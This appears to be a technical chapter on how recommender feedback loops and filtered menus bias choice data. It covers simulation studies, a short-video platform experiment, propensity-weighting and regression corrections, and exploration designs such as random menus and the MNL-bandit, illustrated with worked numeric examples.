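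By the end, residents no longer visited between 21% and 71% of the food venues they had visited at the start, depending on the city and the filter. In the control version, the range was 5% to 30%. Weng and colleagues attribute 55% to 75% of the loss to retraining. They calculated this by subtracting the share of unvisited venues in the control from the share with retraining, then dividing by the share with retraining. Venues in quieter neighbourhoods started with fewer visits and were more likely to lose them all.

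A filter's accuracy on past visits was a poor guide to how many venues it would leave empty. The table shows the results for Boston, with accuracy on a scale from 0 to 1.

| How the filter ranks venues | Accuracy on past visits | Venues left unvisited |
|---|---|---|
| By how often this person has gone there | 0.322 | 46% |
| By similarity to places this person has visited | 0.308 | 21% |
| By where similar people go | 0.271 | 62% |
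| By where people usually go next | 0.066 | 47% |

An operator that chose by accuracy would take the filter in the first row, although the second is almost as accurate and leaves less than half as many venues unvisited. Weng and colleagues also tried moving less popular venues up the list. In Boston this cut the number of unvisited venues by more than half for every filter. Accuracy on past visits, which doesn't reflect that improvement, fell by 11% to 15%.

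Because of the four-month limit on the data, these filters stop recommending a venue after four months without visits. An excellent restaurant that closed that long for repairs could therefore vanish from the lists permanently, a problem that didn't arise in the three-restaurant example.

These figures probably overstate what would happen in a real city. In the main simulations, residents follow the list on every food trip and choose from it in proportion to the filter's scores. Their tastes affect the early data but not their later choices, so the filter increasingly learns from its own output. By contrast, the diner in the three-restaurant example kept choosing between B and C according to her preferences.

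### What simulations leave out

In *Recommendation System Simulations*, Chaney (2021) argues that small changes in how simulated people choose can drastically change the results. She also points out that many simulations give people few or no other ways to find things, and so exaggerate the filter's influence. An observational study she cites estimated that at least 75% of product browsing on Amazon would probably have happened without recommendations. This matters because a few choices made outside the filter can be enough to correct it, as the diner's 35 searches show.

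Simulation results also conflict with some evidence from real platforms. Weng and colleagues note that in several simulations variety rose for individuals but fell across the whole population, whereas a randomised experiment on Spotify found the opposite. A simulation can show that a mechanism can produce an effect, but not how large the effect is on a particular service.

### Evidence from a working platform

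Measuring the loop on a real service requires an event that changes what the filter learns from and a comparison group that the event doesn't affect. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026) studied such an event on a large Chinese short-video platform in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*. For about a week in 2022, the platform gave a small ranking boost to videos in which celebrities urged viewers to go to sleep. The boost applied between 1 and 5 a.m. to a randomly chosen tenth of users, and stopped for each user once one such video appeared. The researchers compared 100,000 of these users with 100,000 users outside that tenth.

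The campaign backfired. Late-night use rose by 14.75% and total use by 2.18% during the campaign week. After the boost ended, total use stayed about 1% higher for six weeks, and late-night use was still 3.6% higher in the eighth week.

Luo and colleagues think the filter had been showing some users less celebrity content than they wanted. Because it rarely showed them any, it received few responses that could correct its estimate, like the learner that never revised A. The boost produced new responses, and the filter then changed what it recommended. This platform suits the argument because each video fills the screen and starts automatically, so users consider everything they are shown at least briefly.

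The filter did change what it served, but not quite as this explanation would suggest. In the eight weeks after the campaign, games took up a 3.9% larger share of the treated users' feeds than of the control group's, and anime a 2.5% larger share. The share for celebrity entertainment, the category closest to the boosted videos, was only 0.6% larger. Luo and colleagues show that the categories that gained most tended to be ones that fans of celebrity content already watched. But the filter also uses the time of day, and the treated users were watching more at night, so their feeds might have changed even if the filter's estimate of their tastes hadn't.

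The researchers also separated what the filter recommended from how often people played what it recommended. The recommendations changed, and people also played a larger share of the videos they were shown in almost every category. A change in the recommendations alone would have pointed to the filter, but the higher play rate could mean either that the filter was choosing better videos within each category or that the campaign had changed the users.

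### Telling a learner's error from a change in taste

A lasting change in someone's tastes can produce the same log as a learner's error. Suppose that after 300 rounds of B and C the diner has grown fonder of both, and A's weight relative to theirs has fallen from 4 to 1. The log still has 200 picks of B, 100 of C and none of A, but a low estimate for A is now closer to the truth. The operator can begin to tell the two cases apart by listing A and B together again. She will pick A two thirds of the time if her tastes haven't changed, and one third of the time if they have. A low share for A could also mean that she has forgotten the place or assumes the assistant left it out for a reason, so the operator should repeat the test over several weeks. The operator would get better evidence by randomly assigning some diners to a filter that kept A on the list throughout, and later showing everyone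 the same menus. If the two groups then choose alike, the retrained filter was wrong about A but didn't change anyone's tastes. If they still choose differently after several weeks with the same menus, the filter has probably changed what people like.

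## Correcting the bias from records of who was shown what

Wang's bounds need no information about individual users, but they rule out almost nothing when the menu lists five restaurants out of six hundred. An operator usually has some information about its users. Its log may include their past orders, location and party size, and the filter may have used the same details to pick the menu. Medical researchers use similar records to compare patients whose doctors chose different treatments. Tomlinson and colleagues, who coined the term "choice set confounding", adapted the medical methods by treating the menu as the treatment and the choice as the outcome.

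### Signs of the problem in travel surveys

They looked for the problem in two surveys of how San Francisco residents travel to work and to the shops. Researchers often use these surveys to test models of context effects, in which one option on a menu changes the appeal of another, as a decoy does. In the commuting survey, 1,661 people could drive alone, take public transport or share a car with one or more others, and 72% of them drove alone. Another 829 people had the same options plus a bike, and 83% of them drove alone. It's hard to see why having a bike would make driving alone more attractive.

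The way analysts built the menus suggests another explanation. They worked out each person's options from the survey answers, listing walking, for example, only if the destination was less than four miles away, and driving only if the person had a licence and the household had a car. People with different menus therefore also differed in where they lived and what they owned, which probably affected how they liked to travel.

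Tomlinson and colleagues fitted a logit model to each survey, then added context effects by letting each option on the menu raise or lower the utility of the others. They measured how much this improved the log-likelihood, then repeated the comparison with models that already included the travellers' characteristics.

| Survey | Gain from context effects | Gain once characteristics are included |
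|---|---|---|
| Commuting | 85 (p < 0.0000000001) | 20 (p = 0.08) |
| Shopping trips | 96 (p < 0.0000000001) | 29 (p = 0.36) |

Adding the characteristics to the plain logit improved the fit far more, by 883 for commuting and 343 for shopping. Most of the apparent context effects seem to have come from different people having different menus, though a p-value of 0.08 doesn't rule out a real context effect on commuting. The analysts reconstructed the menus, so some of the pattern could also come from including options that people didn't have.

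### Counting some choices more than others

Tomlinson and colleagues illustrate the bias with an example much like the delivery app, in which people choose a pet. A quarter of the population are cat people, who pick a dog over a cat a quarter of the time. The rest are dog people, who pick the dog three quarters of the time. Some menus also include a fish, which nobody picks and which doesn't affect anyone's choice. Cat people see the fish a quarter of the time, and dog people three quarters of the time. With 1,600 people, the expected numbers are:

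| | Saw {cat, dog} | Picked the dog | Saw {cat, dog, fish} | Picked the dog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 cat people | 300 | 75 | 100 | 25 |
| 1,200 dog people | 300 | 225 | 900 | 675 |
| Everyone | 600 | 300 (50%) | 1,000 | 700 (70%) |

The fish appears to make dogs more popular. If everyone saw the same menu, 62.5% would pick the dog, with or without the fish.

A person's propensity for a menu is the probability that the filter shows it to them. Inverse propensity weighting weights each choice by 1 divided by this probability. Suppose the log records who is a cat person and who is a dog person. Cat people had a 3/4 chance of seeing {cat, dog}, so each of their choices from it counts 4/3 times. Dog people had a 1/4 chance, so each of theirs counts 4 times. The 300 cat people who saw this menu then count as 400 and the 300 dog people as 1,200, which are their numbers in the whole population.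 The dog gets 75 × 4/3 + 225 × 4 = 1,000 of the 1,600 weighted choices, or 62.5%. On the menu with the fish, the weights swap, and the dog gets 25 × 4 + 675 × 4/3, which is also 1,000.

To fit a choice model this way, the learner maximises a weighted log-likelihood:

sum over all recorded choices of log P(a | M) / [m · e(M | x)]

Here a is the option the person picked from menu M, x is what the log records about the person, and e(M | x) is the propensity. m is the number of different menus in the log; it scales every weight equally, so it doesn't affect the estimates. Tomlinson and colleagues prove that, on average, this sum equals the log-likelihood the model would have if everyone had seen menus drawn uniformly at random.

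The proof needs two conditions. One is positivity, which requires every kind of person to have some chance of seeing every menu of interest. The other, which Tomlinson and colleagues call choice set ignorability, is that the menu depends on the person only through the recorded characteristics:

P(M | person, x) = P(M | x)

An operator can meet this condition by logging every input its filter uses. The condition is harder to defend when people assemble their own menus by clicking around a shop, because an analyst can't explain their clicks from a record of their age and gender.

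#### The same idea for ratings

*Recommendations as Treatments* (Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2016) brought this kind of weighting to recommender systems by applying it to ratings. People mostly watch and rate films they expect to like, so a log of ratings contains too few low ones. In the paper's example, horror fans give every horror film five stars and every romance one star, romance fans do the reverse, and both groups seldom rate the films they dislike. If a system wrongly predicted five stars for those films, few of its mistakes would show up in the log.

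To measure the bias, the researchers took a complete table of film ratings and hid about 95% of it, leaving high ratings visible more often than low ones. They then compared two sets of predictions. The first was perfect except that it gave five stars to many one-star films, and the second was perfect except that it gave five stars to an equal number of four-star films. The true average errors were 0.102 and 0.026. The errors estimated from the visible ratings alone were 0.011 and 0.173, which made the first set look more accurate even though it was worse. With weighting, the average estimates matched the true errors to three decimal places.

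Schnabel and colleagues also tested the weighting on real data. Yahoo's music service had asked some users to rate randomly chosen songs. A model trained on the songs people chose to rate predicted these ratings with a mean squared error of 1.891 without weights and 0.989 with them. In a simulated coat shop, weighting reduced the error from 1.202 to 1.093. The Yahoo result relied partly on randomisation, because the researchers used 5% of the ratings of randomly chosen songs to estimate the propensities.

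A choice depends on everything else on the menu, so the learner needs the probability that the whole menu was shown. If the operator hasn't logged that probability, it is much harder to estimate than the probability of seeing a rating for a single film, which is all the learner needs when it learns from ratings.

### Putting the person into the model

Instead of weighting the choices, the learner can let each option's appeal depend on who is choosing. In a logit model, the weight of option a becomes w(a, x), and

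P(a | M, x) = w(a, x) / (sum of the weights for x of all options on M).

The learner would find that the dog has a third of the cat's weight for cat people and three times the cat's weight for dog people. Averaging over the population gives 1/4 × 1/4 + 3/4 × 3/4, which is again 62.5%. Statisticians call this approach regression. It suits an assistant better than weighting the choices in a model without characteristics, because it predicts both the average and what each kind of person would pick.

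Regression relies on what Tomlinson and colleagues call preference ignorability:

P(a | person, x, M) = P(a | x, M)

Two people with the same recorded characteristics must have the same chance of picking each option. This is usually a stronger assumption than choice set ignorability, because an operator can list everything its filter used but hardly everything that affects what people like to eat.

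The formula for the choice probabilities must also be right. Researchers have tested how much this matters by assigning menus without regard to individual tastes, which rules out choice set confounding. In *The Relevance of Item-Co-Exposure For Exposure Bias Mitigation* (Krause, Deriyeva and colleagues, 2024), online participants each made 40 choices from menus of four educational courses. When some courses appeared about three times as often as the others, several common methods ranked them up to 17 places too high out of 50. Logit models fitted to the recorded menus removed nearly all of this bias. Courses' ranks also shifted by eight to ten places depending on whether they appeared beside popular or unpopular courses, and only models that compared each choice with the rest of the menu corrected for that. The logit did as well as more elaborate choice models, although the researchers acknowledge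 that their dataset may have been too small to show a difference.

A later simulation did find a difference. Krause and Oosterhuis (2025), in *A Non-Parametric Choice Model That Learns How Users Choose Between Recommended Options*, generated choices among 500 items using several formulas. When the logit was the wrong formula, the rank it gave an item could shift by about six places depending on whether the item had appeared with popular or unpopular competitors. A model that learned the formula from the data reduced the shift to less than two places. An operator whose filter always lists a restaurant beside the city's favourites could therefore misjudge it even with perfect records of what each user was shown.

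### Using both at once

A doubly robust method combines a model of how the filter assigns menus with a model of how people choose, and gives the right answer if either is correct. The usual version starts with the choice model's predictions and corrects them with its weighted errors:

estimate of P*(a | M) = average over everyone of [p(a | M, x) + s · (c − p(a | M, x)) / e(M | x)]

P*(a | M) is again the share of the whole population that would pick a from M, and p is the choice model's prediction. For each person, s is 1 if they saw M and 0 otherwise, and c is 1 if they picked a and 0 otherwise.

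Suppose the choice model wrongly gives everyone a 50% chance of picking the dog from {cat, dog}. Among those who saw that menu, it predicts that 150 of the 300 cat people and 150 of the 300 dog people will pick the dog. The actual numbers are 75 and 225, so the errors are −75 and 75. Dividing these by the propensities, 3/4 and 1/4, gives −100 and 300, which add up to 200. Spread over 1,600 people, that adds 12.5 percentage points to the prediction and brings it to the correct 62.5%. If the choice model is right and the propensities are wrong, the errors average out to zero within each group, so it doesn't matter what the learner divides them by. If both are wrong, the estimate can be wrong too.

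Tomlinson and colleagues combine the methods differently, by maximising the weighted likelihood of a model that includes personal characteristics. They warn that this makes the estimates more variable, and suggest using one method alone if the operator is confident in its assumption. *Propensity weighting plus adjustment in proportional hazards model is not doubly robust* (2023) shows that for a common model of survival times, fitting a regression to weighted data doesn't generally give the double protection. Similarly, if the formula for choices is wrong, fitting it with correct weights gives the version that fits best on random menus, which may still predict badly for a particular menu.

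### A test with known answers

To test the corrections, Tomlinson and colleagues simulated people whose choices they could calculate for any menu. Each trial had 10,000 choices among 20 items. People's tastes differed, and the items on a menu also affected one another's appeal. The simulation drew menus uniformly at random a quarter of the time. The rest of the time it favoured items the person liked, and the researchers varied how strongly. They trained the models on part of these data, then tested them on the rest and on a separate set of choices from random menus.

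As the tailoring grew stronger, the plain logit, a logit with personal characteristics, and a model with only context effects all predicted choices from tailored menus better and choices from random menus worse. An operator that could test only on its own tailored menus would have thought all three were improving. Weighting helped both logits on the random menus. It also removed the context-only model's illusory improvement, but made predictions slightly worse when there was little tailoring. The model with both characteristics and context effects, which matched how the simulated people chose, did well without weights.

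Conditions were favourable for weighting, since the random quarter of the menus guaranteed positivity and the data included every characteristic that affected menus or tastes. Weighting helped even though the propensities were only approximate. The researchers estimated each item's chance of appearing separately and multiplied the results, which isn't quite how the simulation produced its menus. This shortcut would be less accurate for lists of fixed length, which were also a problem for models that assume items are noticed independently.

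### Hotel prices on Expedia

The researchers then studied real searches and bookings on Expedia. Their models described each hotel by its price, star rating, review score, location score and whether it was on promotion. The data also included details of the search, such as the number of adults and children.

Context effects on Expedia hardly changed when the models included these details. The gain in log-likelihood fell only from 2,345 to 2,294. Either the context effects are real, or the details don't capture people's tastes. The second explanation seems likely, because an analyst can infer little about which hotels a family prefers from its size. The same details probably had more influence on which hotels Expedia listed, so Tomlinson and colleagues considered weighting the more promising correction.

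Because they couldn't estimate a probability for every possible list of hotels, they averaged the features of the hotels on each list and modelled how those averages varied with the details of the search. This treats a list of mid-priced hotels much like a mixture of cheap and expensive ones with the same average price.

After weighting, the apparent aversion to high prices was much weaker in all four models that Tomlinson and colleagues tried. They attribute this to how Expedia selects hotels. If it lists only hotels that suit a traveller's needs, the traveller can pick the cheapest, and only price seems to matter. A random list would include cheap hotels in the wrong part of town, and the traveller would often pay more to avoid them. The models already accounted for location and star rating, so this explanation works only if travellers' preferences differ in ways the models missed. Weighting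 also reduced the context effects involving price but did not eliminate them.

The explanation is plausible, but the dataset contained no choices from lists assigned independently of the traveller, so the researchers couldn't check whether the weighted models predicted such choices better. They report that weighting raised the simplest model's log-likelihood from −839,499 to −786,653, a much larger change than switching between models produced. This is weak evidence for the explanation, because the two figures were calculated on differently weighted data, and the weighting may have emphasised bookings that were easier to predict. If Expedia also used information about travellers that was missing from the dataset, weighting would have left some of the bias.

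### When the log says nothing about the person

Some logs contain menus and choices but no personal characteristics. The menu is then a clue to what the person likes, if the filter reflected their tastes at least roughly. Tomlinson and colleagues give the example of a service that shows one user two romances and another user two dramas. Given a choice between a romance and a drama, the first user would probably pick the romance and the second the drama.

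Tomlinson and colleagues start with a table that has a row for each person and a column for each item, with a 1 wherever the item was on the person's menu. They use spectral co-clustering, a standard technique, to group people with similar menus, then fit a separate logit model to each group. They prove that a different clustering algorithm can recover the true groups with high probability if people and items come in matching types and an item is more likely to appear on the menus of people of its own type. This difference in probability must also be large enough, given the number of types and the size of the smallest one.

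They tried the method on shopping sessions from the YOOCHOOSE dataset, treating the items a shopper clicked on as the menu and the purchase as the choice. They grouped the items into 29 categories, then sorted the shoppers into two to ten groups. Separate logit models for these groups described the purchases much better than models for randomly formed groups, and much better than a mixture of logit models that inferred the groups from the purchases alone.

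However, shoppers had made these menus themselves, so the menus naturally reflected their tastes, while a filter's menus reflect predictions of the user's tastes. If an assistant has mistaken a user for a vegan, the method will group her with the vegans and give her their preferences. The comparison also measured how well the models described the existing data, but didn't test their predictions for menus assigned in another way. The method can make such predictions only for people already in the log.

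A learner could also include the menu in the model directly, treating "was offered sushi" as a characteristic of the person. Tomlinson and colleagues show that the resulting formula is essentially the same as a context-effects model's, so the learner can't use a good fit to distinguish context effects from choice set confounding. The operator can use such a model to predict choices under the same filter, but the predictions may fail if the filter changes.

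### Menus that some people never see

Weighting can't make up for choices that the filter never allowed. Suppose the filter showed {cat, dog} to every cat person and {cat, dog, fish} to every dog person. Each choice would have a propensity of 1, so it would count once. The dog would get 25% of the choices on the first menu and 75% on the second, the same as without weights. Nothing in the calculation would show that each group had seen only one of the two menus.

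Many filters are deterministic. An assistant that lists the five restaurants with the highest scores, for example, always produces the same list from the same inputs. If the log includes every input, each propensity is 0 or 1, and positivity fails. Leaving an input out of the log makes the lists seem to vary by chance among similar people, but this doesn't solve the problem, because choice set ignorability then fails unless the missing input is unrelated to tastes.

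In *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support*, Sachdeva, Su and Joachims (2020) report that many real systems leave such gaps in their logs, especially systems with many possible actions, and that weighting can then fail catastrophically. They suggest restricting the actions the system may take, using a model to extrapolate to the missing cases, or restricting the new policies it may adopt. For an operator, this could mean comparing only menus that the filter sometimes shows, using a choice model to predict choices from the others, or considering only new filters that stay within what the log covers.

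Menus make the gaps worse because so many menus are possible. Six hundred restaurants allow about 637 billion different lists of five. Stronger assumptions about choice can reduce the number of menus the learner has to observe. Han, Zhong and colleagues study a seller looking for the menu that earns the most in *Learning an Optimal Assortment Policy under Observational Data* (2025). They prove that if all customers follow one logit model, the seller needs enough data on each product in the best menu, but those products need not have appeared together. The shortfall from the best possible revenue shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of times the least-shown of those products appeared. This result helps with missing menus but not with confounding, because it assumes that all customers have the same weights.

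*PASTA* (2025) handles menus missing from the log pessimistically. It collects all the choice models that fit the log reasonably well and judges each menu by the least favourable one, so a restaurant with little data can't get onto the menu through a lucky estimate. In the retraining loop, however, the same caution could keep a good restaurant off the menu permanently. The operator would have to vary the menu on purpose to discover such restaurants.

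### Menus that some people rarely see

A propensity just above zero satisfies positivity but produces very large weights. If the filter shows {cat, dog} to 1% of dog people instead of 25%, only 12 of the 1,200 see it, and each of their choices counts 100 times. If one of the 12 then picks a cat instead of a dog, the estimated share for the dog falls by more than six percentage points, compared with a quarter of a point when the filter showed the menu to 25%. The log holds 312 choices from this menu, but by a standard formula, the weighted estimate is only about as precise as one from 21 equally weighted choices.

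The learner can cap the weights to limit this, which makes the estimate steadier but brings back some of the bias. With a cap of 20, the expected share for the dog would be 44%, closer to the true 62.5% than the unweighted 27% is, but still well short. Schnabel and colleagues find a similar trade-off in their error bound, which suggests that overestimating small propensities can help. They also test a version that divides by the sum of the weights, which often varies less but has a small bias.

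Mistakes in estimated propensities lead to mistakes in the weights. If the learner believes a menu was half as likely as it really was, it counts the choice twice as much as it should. In Schnabel and colleagues' simulations, weighting never did worse than leaving the data unweighted, even with badly estimated propensities. That is encouraging, but each of those propensities depended only on the rating, while an assistant's choice of list may depend on a whole conversation.

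### Inputs the learner ignores

In principle, an operator has a record of everything its filter used. Merkov, Rohde and colleagues at the advertising company Criteo argue in *Confounding is a Pervasive Problem in Real World Recommender Systems* (2025) that ordinary engineering practices often lead learners to ignore part of that record. The effect is the same as if the ignored information had never been recorded.

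This can happen when engineers add an input and later remove it. Suppose an app shows each user one restaurant. Half the users are sushi fans, who book the sushi bar 60% of the time when they see it, while the others book it 10% of the time. Both groups book the pizzeria 40% of the time when they see it. If the app can't tell the groups apart, it should show everyone the pizzeria, because the sushi bar averages only 35%.

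The engineers then let the filter use past orders, and it shows the sushi bar to 90% of the fans and 10% of the others. Bookings rise. Later, they decide that past orders are too much trouble to maintain, and retrain the original model, without past orders, on the latest log. In that log, 55% of people who saw the sushi bar booked it, because most of them were fans. The new filter shows it to everyone, and bookings fall to 35%, below the 40% that the pizzeria would have brought in. The same training procedure worked before, but it fails now because past orders influenced who saw which restaurant.

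Merkov and colleagues simulated this sequence day by day. The click rate dropped the day after the engineers retrained without the extra input. It then recovered, because each day's model learned only from the previous day's log, and the new log no longer depended on that input. The error would last longer in a model trained on all past logs.

The error can also persist during an A/B test. Suppose version A ignores past orders, version B uses them, and the engineers train both on their combined log to have more data. Version A learns from choices that version B's menus shaped and performs worse for as long as the test runs, so the engineers overestimate the benefit of using past orders. Training each version on its own log prevents this but leaves each with less data.

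Dividing the work between teams can have the same result. If one team predicts clicks and another predicts sales after a click, they may choose different inputs for their models. The recommendations depend on both sets of inputs, so each team's model omits something that helped determine what users saw.

Merkov and colleagues' evidence comes from simulations and reasoning about typical systems, so it doesn't show how much these practices cost real platforms. The correction is clear, though. The learner should estimate bookings using every input, then average over the ones it wants to drop. If r is a restaurant, x is the information the filter will keep and h is a user's order history,

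P(booking | the filter shows r, x) = sum over h of P(booking | r, x, h) · P(h | x).

For the sushi bar, this gives 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5, or 35%, and the filter goes back to the pizzeria. When the filter makes several decisions with different inputs, Merkov and colleagues recommend fitting one model with all the inputs and using it to search for the best filter that is simple enough to run. Either way, the log has to keep every input that helped choose a menu, even after engineers have removed that input from the filter.

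## Varying the menu on purpose to learn more

An operator can fill the gaps in its log by showing menus that its filter would never produce. That often means giving someone a worse menu now so that the filter can improve later.

### Random menus and random places

The simplest design is to show a randomly drawn menu instead of a filtered one for a small share of requests. This guarantees positivity and removes choice set confounding. The share of people who pick an option from a random menu is therefore an unbiased estimate of that option's counterfactual choice probability, whatever model describes their choices.

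The difficulty is how seldom any particular option comes up. Suppose an assistant has 1,000 options, lists five at a time and makes 5% of its menus random. In any one interaction, the chance that a given option appears on a random menu is

0.05 × 5 / 1,000 = 1 in 4,000,

and the chance that a given pair appears on one together is

0.05 × (5 × 4) / (1,000 × 999) = about 1 in a million.

Someone who used the assistant once a day would see a given option on a random menu about once in eleven years. An operator with a million interactions a day would show each option on random menus 250 times a day and each pair of options together once a day, but a particular menu of five would appear only about once in 450,000 years. Even a very large operator therefore needs a choice model to apply what it learns from one menu to another.

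To learn about one person, the AI has to pool her choices with other people's or rely on features that options share. If a tenth of restaurants have a terrace, 41% of random lists include at least one that does, and a daily user would see such a list seven or eight times a year. Pooling is faster, but the average may be wrong for a diner with unusual tastes, unless the log records something that sets her apart.

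Alternatively, the operator can fill one of the five places on every list at random and leave the other four to the filter. To compare the two designs, suppose choices follow a logit model in which booking nothing has weight 1, each of the filter's five picks has weight 1, and a random restaurant has weight 0.1.

| Per 1,000 interactions | Filter only | 5% of menus random | One random place on every menu |
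|---|---|---|---|
| Places filled at random | 0 | 250 | 1,000 |
| Bookings of randomly placed restaurants | 0 | 17 | 20 |
| All bookings | 833 | 808 | 804 |

The second design fills four times as many places at random but produces only slightly more bookings of random restaurants, because each one competes with four good ones. When people seldom choose an option, the precision of its estimated weight depends mainly on how many times they choose it. Both designs lose 1.5 bookings for every booking of a random restaurant, so they lose roughly the same number of bookings to reach a given precision. Getting 100 bookings of one such restaurant, enough to estimate its weight to within about 20%, would take five or six million interactions.

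Random menus affect only one request in twenty, but people book from those lists only a third of the time. Filling one place on each list at random makes everyone's list slightly worse. It also never puts two random restaurants on the same list, so the learner can compare them only by comparing each with the filter's favourites. Both designs present the random restaurants as the assistant's suggestions, so neither separates liking a restaurant from trusting the advice.

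### Recording the probabilities

The operator can learn while showing users fewer unpromising options if it draws promising ones more often and records the probabilities. Suppose an assistant fills the fifth place on its menu at random from 100 candidates. It gives the ten most promising a 5% chance each and splits the remaining 50% equally among the other 90. Inverse propensity weighting then gives each choice a weight of 20 if the menu included one of the ten, and 180 if it included one of the others. If the assistant fills several places at random, it has to record the probability of the whole menu.

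### Adding "none of these"

Choices among listed options show only which of them a person prefers. A "none of these" button also shows whether she finds any of them good enough, and it gives the learner a common reference point for menus that share no options. Without the button, the learner couldn't compare A with C from choices on the menus {A, B} and {C, D}. Suppose that with the button, people who see the first menu choose A 50% of the time, B 25% and "none" 25%, while people who see the second choose C 20% of the time, D 10% and "none" 70%. If "none" has weight 1, A's weight is 50/25, or 2, and C's is 20/70, or about 0.29, so A has seven times C's weight.

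This works only if "none" means the same thing on both menus. A diner might press it because she dislikes everything on the list, knows a better place that isn't listed, or has decided to cook. Pressing the button at least distinguishes her from someone who closed the app without reading the list.

### Asking about removed options

The assistant can ask about an option that random menus might take years to show. After the diner books a bistro, it could ask whether she would have preferred a particular ramen bar that it left off the list. Her answer shows which of the two she preferred that evening, without relying on anyone else's choices. Saha and Gaillard (2024) note in *Stop Relying on No-Choice and Don't Repeat the Moves* that people often find it easier to say which of two items they prefer than to score each one, which suggests asking for a comparison rather than a rating.

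One answer gives the learner only limited evidence. Say the bistro has weight 2 and the learner thinks the ramen bar's weight is equally likely to be 0.5 or 4. If her answers follow the same logit model as her choices, answering "the ramen bar" raises the learner's probability that its weight is 4 from 50% to 77%, and answering "the bistro" lowers it to 29%. Her answers may also differ from her choices, because nothing is at stake for her when she answers and the question may sound like a recommendation.

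If the assistant asks only about restaurants that narrowly missed the list, it will never discover one it wrongly ranked last, so the operator should also have it ask about some restaurants chosen at random. Questions about features reveal more than questions about single options. Asking the dog owner in OpenAI's example whether she is open to clown costumes would give the learner information about every clown costume at once.

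Each question takes some of the person's time, so the AI should ask only questions whose answers could change the list. According to *The Value of Experiments in Assortment Optimization* (Ahmadnejadsaein, Bennouna and El Housni, 2026), Liu and others (2023) estimate how much personalised menus would improve with more data on customers' preferences, and use that estimate to decide what data to collect.

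### Choosing a few menus carefully

Random menus are an inefficient way to find out which options are close substitutes. In *Experimental Assortments for Choice Estimation and Nest Identification*, Yu, Ma and Zhao (2026) give the example of a shop that sells two juices, milk and boba tea. When the shop removes the more popular juice, sales of the other juice double, while sales of milk and boba rise by only 20%. The juices are evidently close substitutes, but if the shop always offers or removes milk and boba together, nobody can tell whether those two are as well.

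Their design guarantees that for any two options, some menu includes the first without the second. It gives each option a different binary code and creates two menus for each digit, one with every option that has a 1 there and one with every option that has a 0. With eight options, the codes have three digits, so there are six menus of four options each, plus a control menu with all eight.

In 2025 the researchers ran this design for 21 days on Dream11, an Indian fantasy sports platform, with 70 million users and 72 types of contest. Half the users saw every type, and each of the rest saw one of 14 menus with about half the types removed. A model that grouped contests by how users substituted between them in these data predicted new choices better than both a plain logit and a model that grouped contests by features such as the entry fee.

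In simulations with the same number of menus, the design reduced prediction error by up to 5.5% compared with random menus. Random menus sometimes did better when there were many more of them and plenty of data. The design also relies on long menus. For 1,000 options, it needs only 20 menus, but each would list about 500 options. An assistant could apply it to a shortlist of ten, which would take eight menus of five and an occasional menu of all ten.

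Ahmadnejadsaein and colleagues ask how much a few trial menus can improve a seller's final menu. The seller knows what each product earns but nothing about customers' tastes, which follow a logit model with the option of buying nothing. The researchers measure the seller's worst-case loss, which is the most revenue the seller could lose, across all possible tastes, by not offering the best menu. The table gives the smallest worst-case loss any policy can achieve, as a share of what the highest-earning product earns.

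| Trials before the final menu | Largest possible loss |
|---|---|
| None | 1/2 |
| One menu, shown to one customer | 8/23, or about 35% |
| One menu, shown to a very large number of customers | 1/3 |
| d different menus, each shown to a very large number | 1/(d + 2) |

Trying new menus therefore helps more than showing the same menus to more customers, at least in the worst case. For three products that earn 3, 2 and 1, a single trial menu doesn't improve the guarantee, no matter how many customers see it. With n products, the seller needs at least n − 1 different trial menus to bring the worst-case loss close to zero.

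One reason to vary the menu is that a very popular option can hide people's preferences among the others. If nearly everyone books a famous pizzeria whenever it is listed, the operator learns almost nothing from their choices about whether they would book a particular ramen bar when the pizzeria isn't listed. The operator may therefore learn more by showing a shorter list without the pizzeria than by showing everything at once.

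### The MNL-bandit

These designs fix the trial menus in advance. A bandit algorithm instead uses each choice to decide what to show next, and tries to earn as much as it can while it learns. Agrawal, Avadhanula and colleagues (2017), in *MNL-Bandit*, give one for the logit model, also known as the multinomial logit or MNL. Picking nothing has weight 1, and the algorithm works like this:

1. Give every option an optimistic weight of 1.
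2. Find the menu that would earn the most if the optimistic weights were correct.
3. Show that menu to one customer after another until someone picks nothing, which ends the round.
4. Count how many times customers picked each option on the menu during the round.
5. For each option, average these counts over all the rounds that included it, and add a bonus for uncertainty.
6. Use the results as the new optimistic weights, and return to step 2.

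When each round ends at the first customer who picks nothing, an option's expected count per round equals its weight, whatever else is on the menu. The algorithm can therefore average counts from different menus. Suppose A has weight 0.8 and B has weight 0.4. A round with {A, B} lasts 2.2 customers on average, and A averages 0.8 picks. If C joins with weight 0.6, the average round lasts 2.8 customers, but A still averages 0.8 picks.

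Let v be an option's average count, n the number of rounds that included it, N the number of options and ℓ the number of rounds so far. Then

optimistic weight = v + √(v · b) + b, where b = 48 · log(√N · ℓ + 1) / n.

The bonus shrinks as the option appears in more rounds. If the algorithm leaves an option out, n stays the same while ℓ grows, so the option's bonus slowly rises until the algorithm includes it again. The filter that settled on B and C had no such way to bring A back.

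Agrawal and colleagues measure regret, the expected revenue lost compared with showing the best menu to every customer. After T customers, it is at most

C₁ · √(N · T · log(N · T)) + C₂ · N · log²(N · T),

where C₁ and C₂ are constants that don't depend on the weights. Ignoring logarithms, four times as many customers eventually means about twice the total regret, so the average loss per customer halves. No algorithm can do much better in the worst case.

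The guarantee assumes that all customers choose by the same fixed logit weights, that each option earns between 0 and 1, that no option is more popular than picking nothing, and that removing an option from an allowed menu always leaves another allowed menu. A modified algorithm does not need the popularity condition, but its bound grows with the weight of the most popular option.

An older approach explores for a fixed period and then commits to a menu. In simulations with ten products, menus of four and a million customers, it found the best menu in 97 of 100 runs when the four best products had weight 0.5 and the others 0.25. When the best products had weight 0.3, it succeeded in only 7 runs. The bandit algorithm doesn't require advance knowledge of how different the products are.

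The algorithm needs a lot of customers. With 1,000 options, an option with an average count of 0.4 would still have a bonus of 0.22 after 10,000 rounds that all included it. An assistant also couldn't run the algorithm on one diner, because it would keep showing her the same five restaurants until she booked nothing. Pooling diners solves that problem but treats them as having the same tastes.

### Later versions

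Saha and Gaillard object that users may find repeated menus annoying, and that picking nothing is often not the most likely outcome. Their algorithm can change the menu after every customer. It counts each pick as a win over everything else on the menu, including picking nothing. If an option beats picking nothing with probability p, its weight is p / (1 − p), and the algorithm adds its bonus to the estimate of p. Regret still grows roughly with √(N · T). When people rarely pick nothing, comparing options with picking nothing gives little information, so a second version can compare them with a more popular option instead.

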